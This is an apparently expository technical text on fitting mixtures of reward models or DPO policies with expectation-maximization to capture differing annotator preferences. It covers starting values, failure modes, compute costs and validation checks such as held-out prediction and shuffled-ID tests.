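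A random start can lead to a poor solution, so developers usually run several and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, preferably on held-out comparisons. If 30% of starts lead to the best solution, eight starts have a 94% chance of including at least one that does. Nguyen and Zhang call the time spent on restarts a main drawback of earlier algorithms for ranking mixtures, and restarts take much longer with language models.

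Randomness inside the EM loop does not reliably replace restarts. In Nguyen and Zhang's tests, randomly drawn assignments gave worse estimates, and they suspect the noise led EM to a bad local optimum.

### Clustering the annotators first

Clustering methods try to start EM near the right answer. For example, EM can start from the K-means clusters in Cluster DPO, which groups people by the average embedding of the texts they preferred. But an embedding reflects a text's topic as well as the qualities people disagree about, so annotators may be grouped together because they saw similar prompts.

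Differences between prompts can largely obscure differences between types of annotator. Suppose the two responses to each prompt differ in length by one unit, and two types of annotator choose the longer one with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose also that typical response length varies across prompts with a standard deviation of three units. After 15 comparisons per annotator, the average length of the chosen responses differs between the types by 0.4, but the choice of prompts alone gives each annotator's average a standard deviation of about 0.8. Splitting annotators at the midpoint between the two types' averages would misplace about 40% of them.

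Subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's removes whatever the two responses share, including most of the topic. In the same example, the difference in length averages 0.4 for one type and −0.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.24 within each type, so splitting at zero misplaces only 5% of the comparisons.

A further refinement follows from the growth formula. Fit one reward model to everyone, then give annotator $i$ the vector

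$$s_i = \sum_j (1 - p_{ij})\,\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the single model gives to the recorded choice and $\phi$ is the feature vector. This is the gradient of the annotator's log-likelihood, so it points toward the preferences that would explain this person better than the single model does. Choices that the single model already predicts with confidence count for little. In the three-annotator example, the values are 1.33 for A, −1.67 for B and 0.33 for C, and K-means with two clusters puts A and C together.

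EM uses the same vectors. Near the single-model solution, each round amplifies the difference between the types most strongly along the direction in which these vectors vary most, relative to the variation expected by chance. Clustering the vectors finds that direction directly and avoids the slow early rounds.

Developers should divide each annotator's vector by the number of comparisons that annotator made, or the clusters may separate prolific annotators from the rest. They should also reduce the vectors to a few principal components, since an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and most add only noise to the distances that K-means uses.

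This kind of starting value still fails when a person's taste changes with the prompt, because the differences cancel out and the person seems to have no preference.

### Spectral starts

Nguyen and Zhang offer the best-supported starting method, though it is for rankings of fixed items. It turns each ranking into a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair of items showing which ranked higher. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which these lists vary most, and runs K-means on the rankings' positions along those directions. Within each cluster, it calculates how often each item beats each other item, converts these shares to log-odds, and finds the rewards whose differences best match the log-odds.

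The error of this starting point has a proven bound when the types are equally common and disagree about only some of the items. One part of the error comes from estimating rewards with limited data and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings. The other part comes from putting rankings in the wrong cluster and shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of disputed items grows.

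In simulations where the types disagreed on only five of 100 items, the spectral start consistently gave better initial estimates than random starts or a start based on matching moments. EM then improved the spectral estimates further.

Language-model annotators seldom judge the same responses, so few of them would have comparable lists. Developers who control data collection can include questions that everyone answers and apply the same decomposition to the table of annotators and questions. If the two types choose a given answer with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on each of 15 such questions, the main direction in this table has 3.24 times the variance expected by chance, as in the growth table. For rankings that cover only some of the items, Nguyen and Zhang suggest clustering people by how similarly they order the items they have in common.

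### Outside information and pilot fits

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest two other sources for the first assignment, annotator demographics and a language model used as a judge. Demographic groups need not match types. They only have to be better than a random assignment, since EM revises the assignment in the next round. A judge could read a sample of each person's choices and estimate which of several described tastes they fit, but this limits the first assignment to tastes that someone thought to describe.

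For large models, the most practical choice is often to first fit small reward heads on a frozen network, as suggested earlier for EM-DPO with a small $\beta$. Refitting the heads takes little compute, so developers can run this pilot fit many times from different starting values and use the responsibilities from the best run to weight the first M-step of the large fit.

The pilot can't separate people who disagree about something the frozen features don't represent. If it is fitted to few comparisons, its assignments may also be overconfident, and the large model will start with those errors. Shrinking the responsibilities toward the mixture weights, or computing them from comparisons the heads weren't trained on, makes it easier for EM to correct the errors.

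MaxMin-RLHF also depends on its starting models, and the successful clustering test by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't show how well the algorithm would do from worse ones.

### Annealing

Annealing starts with deliberately vague responsibilities and sharpens them as the models improve, so that early mistakes don't become permanent. In the annotator-level mixture, the E-step becomes

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j p_{ij\ell}^{1/\alpha}}$$

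with $\alpha$ above 1 at first and equal to 1 at the end. With $\alpha = 5$, fifteen comparisons count as three.

Bohne and colleagues suggest penalties for Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO that follow a schedule of this kind, and an additional penalty that keeps the mixture weights close to uniform early in training. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 to make assignments more confident means the procedure no longer maximizes the likelihood and moves toward hard assignment, which exaggerates the types.

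Starting with too large an $\alpha$ can also leave EM stuck near the single-model solution. Near that solution, $\alpha$ divides the growth factor, so types at 0.7 and 0.3, with 15 answers each, separate only if $\alpha$ is below 3.24. Above that, every round brings the models closer together. If a schedule begins at 5 and stays there long enough, the models become nearly identical, and EM remains near the saddle point where it started even after $\alpha$ is reduced. Developers can avoid this by starting just below the critical value, or by adding a little noise to the models each time they reduce $\alpha$.

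### Refits that are too short

Classical EM solves each M-step exactly. With a neural network, developers choose how long to train, and both extremes can ruin the fit.

If the refit is too short, the models barely change and the responsibilities stay close to the mixture weights. Suppose the true reward weights are 0.85 and −0.85, but the models have only reached 0.05 and −0.05 after a short refit. An annotator of the first type who chose the longer response in 10 or 11 of 15 comparisons gets a responsibility of about 0.57 for the right type, compared with 0.99 under fully trained models. As with a small $\beta$ in EM-DPO, the models then separate more slowly in the next refit because the responsibilities are so flat.

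Flat responsibilities can also mean that the data contain no types. To check whether the refit was too short instead, developers can keep one round's responsibilities fixed and train several times longer. If the responsibilities computed from held-out comparisons then spread out, the refit was too short. It also helps to start each refit from the previous round's models, because resetting them to the reference policy makes each refit repeat the earlier training.

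### Refits that are too long

If a refit runs too long, a large network can memorize the choices of the annotators assigned to it, which fixes early assignments. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to the choices it trained on and 50% to other people's. Over 15 comparisons, the odds in favor of an annotator's current type are $1.9^{15}$, or about 15,000 to 1, so EM returns the starting clusters whatever the annotators' real preferences are.

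Three signs together suggest that EM has locked in its early assignments. Responsibilities jump to nearly 0 or 1 in the first one or two iterations, and almost no annotator changes type afterwards. The training log-likelihood is far above the held-out log-likelihood. Runs from different starting values produce different groups, with equally certain assignments in each run.

Soft responsibilities weaken the lock-in but don't prevent memorization. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so a network can learn to predict each recorded choice almost perfectly, even if the comparison has a small weight. If training continues long enough, all K models memorize the whole dataset, and the responsibilities drift back toward the mixture weights. A refit that was too short looks similar, but its training loss is still close to that of the starting models, while the loss after memorization is close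 to zero.

The remedy, as with reward models, is to compute responsibilities from comparisons the models didn't train on. Training and held-out comparisons should be split by conversation or prompt, since two comparisons from the same conversation can share text that the network has memorized. The split should also stay the same in every round, because models carried over between rounds retain what they learned from earlier training comparisons.

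Holding out comparisons reduces the evidence for the E-step. If an annotator has 15 comparisons and the developers reserve five, the responsibilities rest on those five, which are often too few to identify a type. Cross-fitting avoids this by training two sets of K models instead of one, each on a different half of everyone's comparisons. Each set scores the half it didn't see, and the E-step adds the two scores. Both sets must start from the same responsibilities so that type 1 means the same group in each. With only two or three comparisons per person, small reward heads with a penalty on their weights are a safer choice than a large network.

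### One type absorbing everyone

A small early advantage can also let one type take over. Suppose two types start with equal mixture weights, but one type's model is slightly better trained and gives the average choice a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the other. Over 15 comparisons, the type with the better model gets a responsibility of about 0.81 for a typical annotator. Its mixture weight then rises to about 0.81, and in the next round its responsibility reaches 0.95, even if neither model changes. The other type receives less and less data, so it can't catch up.

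When EM collapses onto one type, that type's mixture weight rises toward 1 while the others shrink. The sum of a type's responsibilities is more useful to monitor, because it shows how many annotators' worth of data the type has left. Two or three annotators' worth is too little to train a network.

Developers can keep one type from absorbing the others by chance by giving every model the same number of training steps and fixing the mixture weights at 1/K for the first few rounds. They can also add a few imaginary annotators to each type when updating the weights. All of these methods favor types of equal size, so the final rounds should use the ordinary updates in case one type really is rare. If a type then shrinks to nothing from several different starts, the data probably don't support it.

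A type can also specialize in one person. If a single annotator made 500 comparisons, a model fitted to that person alone might improve the average log-probability of those choices from −0.69 to −0.30, a total gain of about 195. A mixture weight of one in a thousand subtracts only 6.9 from the annotator's log-likelihood. The likelihood therefore strongly favors using one of the K types for a prolific annotator. Limiting how many comparisons each person contributes to the fit weakens this effect.

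## Computing cost with language models

Longer refits, held-out scoring and repeated starts all take computing time. With a language model, each round of EM requires training several large networks, so computing time often limits which of these precautions developers can take.

### The work in one round

For a dataset of $n$ comparisons with $c$ responses each, the E-step computes the log-probability of every response under every policy, which takes $Kcn$ forward passes (a forward pass runs one prompt and response through the network). The M-step consists of $K$ weighted training runs, each processing $cn$ responses per pass over the data. Training on a response takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.

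Developers score the responses under the reference policy only once and store the results. The following counts are for the GlobalOpinionQA experiment, which has 48,000 two-way comparisons and four policies.

| Work | Responses processed | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, once | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| E-step, every round | 384,000 | 384,000 |
| M-step, every round, one pass over the data | 384,000 | 1,152,000 |

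The E-step therefore accounts for about a quarter of the computation in each round. If every training run recomputed the reference policy's scores, five rounds would take 1.92 million reference passes instead of 96,000. Ternary comparisons raise all these counts by half.

Chidambaram and colleagues note that memory grows linearly with the number of types, K, and that computing time grows at least linearly, since more types may also need more rounds to converge.

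### What EM-DPO cost

Chidambaram and colleagues ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They used a batch size of 4 and 150 warm-up steps for the learning rate. They limited prompts to 256 tokens and each prompt with its response to 512 tokens.

They report that one DPO run took about 15 minutes on average, but they don't define a run. If a run trains one policy for one round on all eight GPUs, it uses 2 GPU-hours. Four policies over five rounds then use 40 GPU-hours, or five hours on that machine. If a run trains all four policies for one round, the total is 10 GPU-hours.

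Under the first reading, scoring at the same speed would add about 2.7 GPU-hours per E-step, or about 13 over five rounds. That is small for language-model training, but it covers only one start on short survey answers. Longer responses, more types and restarts would each multiply the total.

Bohne and colleagues report no hardware or run times for Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO. Their main experiments use GPT-2, so the results provide little evidence of how much compute a 7-billion-parameter model would need.

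### Memory for K models

A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so four copies take 56 GB. Training also stores the gradients and, with RMSprop, a running average of their squares, each as large as the model. Training one policy therefore takes at least 42 GB, and an 80 GB GPU can't hold two policies in training.

Policies that share no parameters can train one after another while the others stay on disk, so K full copies mainly take storage and time. The alternatives replace the full copies with smaller parts added to one shared model. The table uses the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

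| Design | Weights for four types | Trained numbers per type | Separate pass through the body for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policies | 56 GB | 7 billion | Yes |
| Output layers on a frozen body | 15 GB | 131 million | No |
| Low-rank adapters on one model | 14.1 GB | 8.4 million | Yes |
| Reward heads on a frozen body | 14.0 GB | 4,096 | No |

A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. For a $d \times d$ matrix and an adapter of rank $r$, this adds $2rd$ numbers. The table assumes rank 16 and two adapted matrices in every layer, so each type needs 2 × 16 × 4,096 × 64 numbers, or 17 MB.

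*LoRA on the Go* (2025), which describes a method for choosing among many adapters, reports that 260 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B took 6.8 GB in total, about 26 MB each, while the base model took 30.6 GB.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that directs requests to different models. The system replaces six copies of a 150-million-parameter model with one copy and six adapters, which reduces memory sixfold. This calculation includes only one adapted matrix per adapter, so the true overhead is larger if the adapters change several matrices per layer. The memory saving is still large, and it improves with model size because a matrix grows with $d^2$ and its adapter only with $d$.

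Adapters save memory but little computation. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains an ensemble of adapters on one frozen language model. It copies each batch once per adapter, runs the copies in parallel and computes responsibilities from the table of log-probabilities. When memory is short, it processes the adapters in groups. The adapters share the base model's weights, but their computations differ from the first adapted layer on, so four types still need four passes through those layers.

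Developers can avoid some of this computation by adapting only the last layers. If the adapters change only the last quarter of the network, all types can share one pass through the first three quarters, so scoring under four types takes 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.75 full passes instead of 4.

*Soft Specialists* computes responsibilities for each training example, so annotator-level mixtures would require computing them for each annotator. Either each batch must contain all the comparisons from every annotator it includes, or the code must keep running totals of each annotator's log-probabilities.

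Bohne and colleagues use policies that share a body but have separate output layers, or heads. They call these heads lightweight, which is fair for a 7-billion-parameter model, where each adds about 2% to the parameter count. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights and one output layer has 39 million, so adding three separate heads nearly doubles the model's size.

### Storing embeddings once

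The design that needs the least compute freezes the whole body and fits only reward heads. Because the body never changes, developers can run each response through it once and store the resulting feature vector. For two-way comparisons, they need only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' vectors. The 48,000 comparisons above then fit in a table with one row per comparison and 4,096 columns, which takes 0.8 GB in 32-bit numbers.

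After that, EM no longer needs the language model.

- The E-step multiplies the table by four weight vectors, which takes about 800 million multiplications. Running one 100-token response through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion.
- The M-step is a weighted logistic regression for each type. One step of Newton's method, a standard solver, takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, and ten steps are usually plenty.

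A full round for four types therefore takes about as much compute as scoring 50 responses, compared with 1.5 million responses for EM-DPO. Extracting the features would take about 40 minutes on one GPU at the speed estimated above. Eight starts of 50 rounds each would add less than a quarter to that time.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes two of these designs, small heads on a shared model and adapters that each have a linear head. It uses ensembles to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, so all the members are trained to model the same preferences. A preference mixture can use the same networks, with responsibilities as weights in the loss.

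Freezing the body has three drawbacks. First, types can differ only in how they weigh features that the body already computes. Second, a linear head has many weights to fit from a rare type's few comparisons. If a type has 50 annotators who each make 32 comparisons, it has 1,600 comparisons for 4,096 weights, and a head without a penalty can usually fit all the comparisons perfectly. Third, with a penalty, EM's guarantee applies to the log-likelihood minus the penalty rather than the log-likelihood itself.

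Third, developers still have to train K policies afterward, with one weighted DPO run per type. If one pass over the data is enough, this takes 8 GPU-hours under the first reading of Chidambaram and colleagues' run time, compared with 40 for full EM-DPO. If each policy needs five passes, training takes the same 40 GPU-hours, and the pilot saves only the E-steps and any restarts.

Storing features works less well for policies. An output layer needs a feature vector for every token instead of one per response, which would take about 80 GB for 96,000 responses of 100 tokens. The DPO loss is also not a logistic regression, so the M-step is no longer guaranteed to have a single optimum.

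Bohne and colleagues allow developers to freeze K existing policies and train only the gate. The probabilities $p_{jk}$ then never change, so developers can score every response once under each policy and fit the gate from the stored results.

### Shorter M-steps and incremental E-steps

EM doesn't lower the likelihood as long as the M-step doesn't lower $Q$, so developers can stop training early in each M-step. The E-step then takes a larger share of the compute. If each refit covers a tenth of the data, scoring everyone's comparisons under all the policies takes about three-quarters of the round's compute.

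Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed how to shorten the E-step as well. They observed that both steps of EM maximize the same lower bound, $F(\gamma,\theta)$ from the first section. Updating one annotator's responsibilities can therefore raise $F$ while everyone else's stay fixed. On a mixture problem, they found that this incremental version converged faster than ordinary EM.

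With 1,500 annotators, a developer could rescore 150 at a time, which cuts each update from 384,000 forward passes to 38,400. To update the mixture weights, the code only has to keep a running total of responsibilities for each type, subtracting the old values and adding the new ones.

The next M-step should still train on a sample drawn from all annotators, using stored responsibilities for those the E-step didn't rescore. Training only on the 150 rescored annotators can lower the other annotators' terms in $F$. The Mix-DPO loop does train only on the current batch, so the forward pass that computes the responsibilities can also be used for training, and the E-step adds almost no computation. The published loop then scores the batch again under the updated policies, which adds about a third to its computation.

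Incremental EM keeps a weaker guarantee than ordinary EM. If the M-step never lowers $F$, then $F$ never falls, but the log-likelihood can. The two are related by

$$\ell(\theta) = F(\gamma,\theta) + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\gamma_i \,\|\, \gamma_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $\gamma_i(\theta)$ is the up-to-date responsibility vector and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the stored responsibilities are current. Suppose an M-step raises $F$ by 1 and also moves the models closer to the stored responsibilities, so the sum shrinks by 2. The log-likelihood then falls by 1, although nothing is wrong.

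Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, prove that incremental EM converges to the same fixed points as ordinary EM under quite general conditions. Neal and Hinton had shown that a local maximum of $F$ is also a local maximum of the likelihood, but this doesn't prove convergence, because a procedure can raise $F$ at every step without reaching a local maximum.

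Gunawardana and Byrne illustrate the gap with a coin that lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. Someone tosses it twice and reports only that the results matched. The probability of this report is $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, which is highest when $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Ordinary EM starting from 0.45 moves toward 0. If the E-step has to keep its estimated probability of two heads between 0.4 and 0.6, $F$ still never falls, but EM stops at $\theta = 0.4$, where the probability of the report is only 0.52.

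Incremental EM avoids this problem because each annotator eventually gets exact responsibilities. A permanent cap on responsibilities or a permanent flattening penalty doesn't avoid it. The proof also doesn't cover training on small batches, which can lower $F$. To check progress, developers need to run a full E-step occasionally, since both $F$ and the log-likelihood depend on every annotator's scores under the current models.

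Neal and Hinton also describe a variant for cases where most values of the hidden variable have almost no probability. In a preference mixture, this variant updates an annotator's responsibilities only for the plausible types and checks the others occasionally. The M-step can also skip comparisons whose weight for a type is close to zero. This saves more computation but only approximates the full refit.

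If the average annotator has 1.5 plausible types out of four, both halves of the round take about 38% as much compute. With hard assignment, each comparison trains one model, so training compute doesn't grow with K. But hard assignment is still biased, and when responsibilities are roughly equal across types, as they are after a single choice per person, soft EM can't skip any types.

### Warm starts and restarts

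Chidambaram and colleagues don't say whether each round continues training the previous round's policies or restarts from the reference policy. If a policy needs five passes over the data to fit its type, five rounds that continue training can make one pass each, while five rounds that restart would need 25 passes in total.

A warm start must still use the original reference policy in the DPO loss. Some trainers create the reference by copying the model they load. In the second round, the loss would then compare the policy with its own earlier version, and the policy's implied reward would no longer match the one the E-step uses. Loading the stored reference scores prevents this error.

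Warm-started policies also keep what they memorized, so a reasonable compromise is to warm-start during EM, then train the final policies once from the reference policy with the final responsibilities. This adds one full training run per type. Cross-fitting mainly requires extra storage. It needs no extra training passes, because each of its two sets of models trains on only half the comparisons.

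Training time grows in proportion to the number of starts, so eight full starts of EM-DPO would take 320 GPU-hours at the rate estimated above. Running all eight for one round and continuing only the best would take 96, but this could discard a run that starts near the single-model solution, improves slowly at first and would still end up ahead. Restarting the pilot fit on stored embeddings instead avoids almost all of this computation.

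### Serving K policies

After training, each user's request usually needs only one policy. But with full copies, all four have to stay in memory or load on demand, and the copy for a type with 5% of the users will often be idle.

Adapters remove most of this overhead. The server runs one base model for all users and applies the adapter for each user's type. A rank-16 adapter adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for each adapted matrix, and requests from users of different types can share a batch.

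For a known user, the server can look up the stored responsibilities. A new user has none, so the server has to compute them. Scoring 15 comparisons under four policies takes 120 forward passes, plus 30 for the reference policy. Reward heads on a frozen body need only 30 in total. *LoRA on the Go* chooses adapters for each request by running a probe pass with every adapter, and generates text with only the few it selects. This needs no user history, but the choice depends on the content of the request, which may reveal little about the user's preferences.

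Blending K policies by averaging their predictions at every token takes K passes per token if the policies are full copies or adapters. Bohne and colleagues suggest activating only the few policies with the highest gate weights. Their mixture policy, $\sum_k \eta_k \pi_k$, can be sampled exactly with even less computation by drawing one type $k$ with probability $\eta_k$ and generating the whole response with $\pi_k$.

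Developers who can't identify users' types might prefer a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues merge their four policies into one by repeatedly training it with weighted DPO, giving more weight to whichever type is currently worst off. They report that the first round of generating and scoring text takes about an hour and each of the 20 iterations takes 15 minutes. The total is about six hours, or 48 GPU-hours if the procedure uses the whole machine, which is slightly more than the estimated GPU-hours for training the mixture.

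The merged policy takes no more compute to serve than an ordinary model. On GlobalOpinionQA, its worst regret for any type (how much less reward it gets than that type's own policy) was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model. On the personality data, it was 3.44 compared with 4.14. Overconfident policies can inflate these regrets, as they can the reward margin. The regrets are also measured for the types EM found, which may not be the real groups.

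## Checking a fitted mixture

EM returns K types from any dataset, even one in which all the annotators want the same thing, so developers need evidence from outside the fit that the types are real. All the checks below take little compute for reward heads on stored embeddings. The checks that require repeated fits take a lot of compute for full policies, so it makes sense to check the pilot fit first.

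### Predicting the rest of an annotator's choices

Before training, developers set aside some annotators, perhaps a fifth, and fit the mixture to the others. They then split each held-out annotator's comparisons into two halves, keeping comparisons from the same conversation together. With the models and mixture weights frozen, the first half $S_i$ determines the responsibilities, and these determine the prediction for each choice $j$ in the other half:

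$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{s \in S_i} p_{isk}}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_{s \in S_i} p_{is\ell}}, \qquad P_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\,p_{ijk}$$

The score is the average of $\log P_{ij}$. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea without EM. A network infers a hidden vector from a few of one user's comparisons, and the reward model uses that vector to predict the user's preferences.

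Computing the responsibilities and the score from the same choices can give the mixture an advantage, because the responsibilities give more weight to whichever model happens to fit those choices best. Using separate choices for each removes this advantage.

The mixture also has more parameters than one ordinary model, and size alone can improve predictions. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on PRISM was about three percentage points more accurate at predicting held-out users' choices than a matching 0.5-billion-parameter model. The baseline should therefore be a single model with about as many trained parameters as the whole mixture. For a mixture of four linear heads, the baseline could be one small network on the same embeddings.

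Two more baselines need no training. One replaces the annotator's responsibilities with the mixture weights, and the other replaces them with those of another annotator chosen at random. If either baseline predicts as well as the annotator's own responsibilities, knowing the annotator's type doesn't improve the predictions.

In a made-up example, two equally common types choose the longer response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and the single model gives this choice probability 0.55. Four held-out annotators have six comparisons each.

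| Annotator (illustrative) | Chose the longer, first half | Responsibility of type 1 | Predicted chance of the longer | Chose the longer, second half | Log-probability, mixture | Log-probability, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 of 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 2 of 3 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| E | 0 of 3 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1 of 3 | −1.91 | −2.19 |
| F | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 3 of 3 | −1.36 | −1.79 |
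| G | 1 of 3 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 | −2.38 | −1.99 |
| Total | | | | | −7.66 | −7.98 |

For D, the choices in the first half have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 under type 1 and 0.3³ = 0.027 under type 2, so the responsibility of type 1 is 0.512/0.539 = 0.95. The predicted chance of choosing the longer response is therefore 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.77.

The mixture gains 0.32 in total, or 0.08 per annotator. But G's first three answers pointed to the wrong type, and the gains vary so much that the standard error of the average is 0.18. With the same average and spread, the average gain would be three standard errors above zero at about 180 annotators. Developers should calculate this error across annotators rather than comparisons, because one wrong responsibility affects all the predictions for that annotator.

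It helps to report accuracy next to the log-probability. A mixture that ranks responses better but is overconfident can gain accuracy and lose log-probability.

### Shuffling the annotator IDs

To test whether a mixture's gain over a single model depends on who made each choice, developers can shuffle the annotator IDs across the training comparisons, do the same within the held-out set, and repeat the whole fit. Each ID keeps the same number of comparisons, but they are now a random collection of different people's choices. If the mixture still beats the single model, that gain must come from something other than types of people, most likely the extra parameters or the averaging of K slightly different models.

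One shuffled fit gives a rough answer. For a proper test, developers can run 19 shuffled fits and compare the real gain with the gain from each. If the IDs don't matter, the real gain will be the largest of the 20 only 5% of the time. This test is practical for reward heads but hardly ever for policies.

The growth factor from the section on starting values allows a similar check with less computation. With types at 0.7 and 0.3 and 15 answers per annotator, it is about 3.24 with the real IDs and should fall to about 1 after shuffling.

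Shuffling annotator IDs removes other patterns besides shared taste. If people write their own prompts, one annotator's comparisons also share topics, and the mixture may fit the real data better than the shuffled data by sorting annotators by topic. Developers can preserve this pattern by swapping IDs only between comparisons on the same topic. If everyone answered the same questions, they can swap IDs within each question, which also preserves each question's win rate.

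Analysts can check a fitted mixture by moving whole conversations from one annotator to another. If the mixture's gain remains, the types probably describe conversations rather than people, and the likelihood should group choices by conversation.

### Recovering known types

If neither check finds anything, the annotators may have the same preferences, or there may be too little data to detect their differences. Simulated data can help distinguish these cases. Developers keep the real prompts, responses and number of comparisons per annotator, assign each annotator a type, and draw the choices from that type's reward model. They then rerun the whole fit, including the method for choosing starting values.

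The first simulation can use the fitted models as the known types. Later simulations can shrink the differences between these models to a half or a quarter of their original size. The smallest difference that the fit still recovers indicates how small a disagreement the real data could have revealed.

The simulation needs a realistic number of comparisons per annotator, which varies widely between datasets. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each, and 40 annotators of Reddit summaries with about 3,750 comparisons each. If the real pairs come from rankings, the simulation should draw rankings and split them into pairs in the same way, because independent pairs would make recovery look too easy.

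The order of the fitted types is arbitrary, so to compare the fitted models with the true ones, developers can try every pairing of fitted and true types (24 for four types) and keep the best. To compare annotators' fitted types with their true types, they can use the adjusted Rand index, which needs no pairing. It counts the pairs of annotators that share a type in both groupings and subtracts the number expected by chance.

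Write $n_{ab}$ for the number of annotators of true type $a$ that the fit assigns to type $b$, $n_a$ and $n_b$ for the group sizes in the two groupings, $N$ for the number of annotators, and $C(n) = n(n-1)/2$ for the number of pairs among $n$ people. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ab} C(n_{ab}) - E}{\tfrac12\big[\sum_a C(n_a) + \sum_b C(n_b)\big] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_a C(n_a)\,\sum_b C(n_b)}{C(N)}$$

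*Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) uses the adjusted Rand index to score clustering algorithms and credits it to Hubert and Arabie (1985). A value of 1 means perfect agreement between two groupings, random groupings score about 0, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

Suppose 100 annotators are split evenly between two types, and the fit assigns 45 of each type correctly. The adjusted Rand index is (2,000 − 1,213)/(2,450 − 1,213) = 0.64, although 90% of the assignments are correct. If instead 90 of the annotators are of one type and the fit assigns all 100 to that type, 90% of the assignments are again correct, but the index is 0.

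The index can be low even when the fit is as good as possible. With types at 0.7 and 0.3 and nine comparisons per annotator, about 10% of annotators look more like the other type, so even the true models would score only about 0.64. Developers should also calculate the index using the true models. If the fit scores 0.60 against a maximum of 0.64, the fitting works, and better assignments require more comparisons per annotator. If it scores 0.20, the problem is in the fitting.

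### Comparing restarts

Running EM five to ten times from different starting values shows whether the types depend on the start. Developers can calculate the adjusted Rand index between each pair of runs' assignments and compare it with the runs' held-out log-likelihoods. The starting values must differ between runs, and K-means with the same random seed returns the same clusters.

If the runs reach different likelihoods, EM is stopping at local optima. If they reach nearly the same likelihood with different groups, several sets of types fit the data about equally well, and developers shouldn't interpret any of them as real groups of people. Even if the runs agree, they may all have sorted annotators by topic rather than by preference.

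The responsibilities also need a check. The average of each annotator's largest responsibility is the share of annotators expected to be assigned correctly if the mixture is correct. To test this, developers can assign each held-out annotator twice, once from each half of their comparisons, and measure how often the two assignments agree.

When the two types have choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and each half has seven comparisons, the assignment from each half is correct 87% of the time, so the two assignments agree 78% of the time. If the largest responsibilities average 0.99 and the mixture has two equally common types, the assignments should agree about 98% of the time. Agreement on only 60% of annotators would mean the responsibilities are far too confident.

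### From symptom to cause

The causes in this table are explained in earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The log-likelihood falls between rounds | Small-batch training lowered the M-step objective, or the two steps use different values of $\beta$ | Score all annotators under the current models, and use the same $\beta$ in both steps |
| Responsibilities stay near the mixture weights | Identical starting models, refits that are too short, or too little evidence per annotator | Hold the responsibilities fixed and train longer, then run the simulation |
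| Responsibilities reach 0 or 1 in the first rounds, and held-out predictions are poor | The models memorized choices, or pairs from one ranking count as independent evidence | Compute responsibilities from comparisons the models didn't train on, and use the ranking likelihood |
| One mixture weight rises toward 1 | One model had an early advantage | Give the models equal training steps and fix the weights for the first rounds |
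| A type consists of one or two people | Prolific annotators dominate the likelihood | Limit the number of comparisons per person |
| The gain survives shuffling | Extra parameters or averaging | Use a single larger model |
| Runs differ in likelihood | Local optima | Run more starts, and split any type that covers two groups |
| Runs match in likelihood but not in groups | The data don't identify the types | Collect more comparisons per annotator, or ternary comparisons |

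### Which checks the published methods ran

In the recovery test for MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted their simulated users perfectly, which corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of 1. They don't report whether the inferred cluster predicted a held-out user's other choices better than a single model of equal size.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on opinion data with 32 answers from each held-out user. They could have inferred each user's type from 16 answers and predicted the other 16, but they scored the policies by the users' known countries instead. They report no recovery test on either dataset. They also chose K = 4 from validation margins, although they had built the personality data from three personalities.

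Mix-DPO doesn't use annotator IDs, so neither the held-out-half test nor the ID shuffle applies to it. Bohne and colleagues tracked the average responsibilities, which stayed close to one third. They compared the mixture with plain DPO, but not with a single policy that has as many parameters as the three heads combined. None of the three papers reports a shuffled-ID control or a comparison of restarts in its main text.

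### Tests on real annotators

No published work seems to report held-out results on real annotators with IDs for an EM-fitted mixture of language-model rewards or policies. *The Sign Estimator* comes fairly close, since it includes a hard-assignment EM baseline on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) fits clusters of users with a variant called leaky EM, but for robot control.

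The most relevant evidence on real annotators is discouraging, though it comes from a related model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) models each user's reward as a weighted sum of basis rewards, as LoRe does, but splits the weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. The paper fits this model by gradient descent to PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who made each choice.

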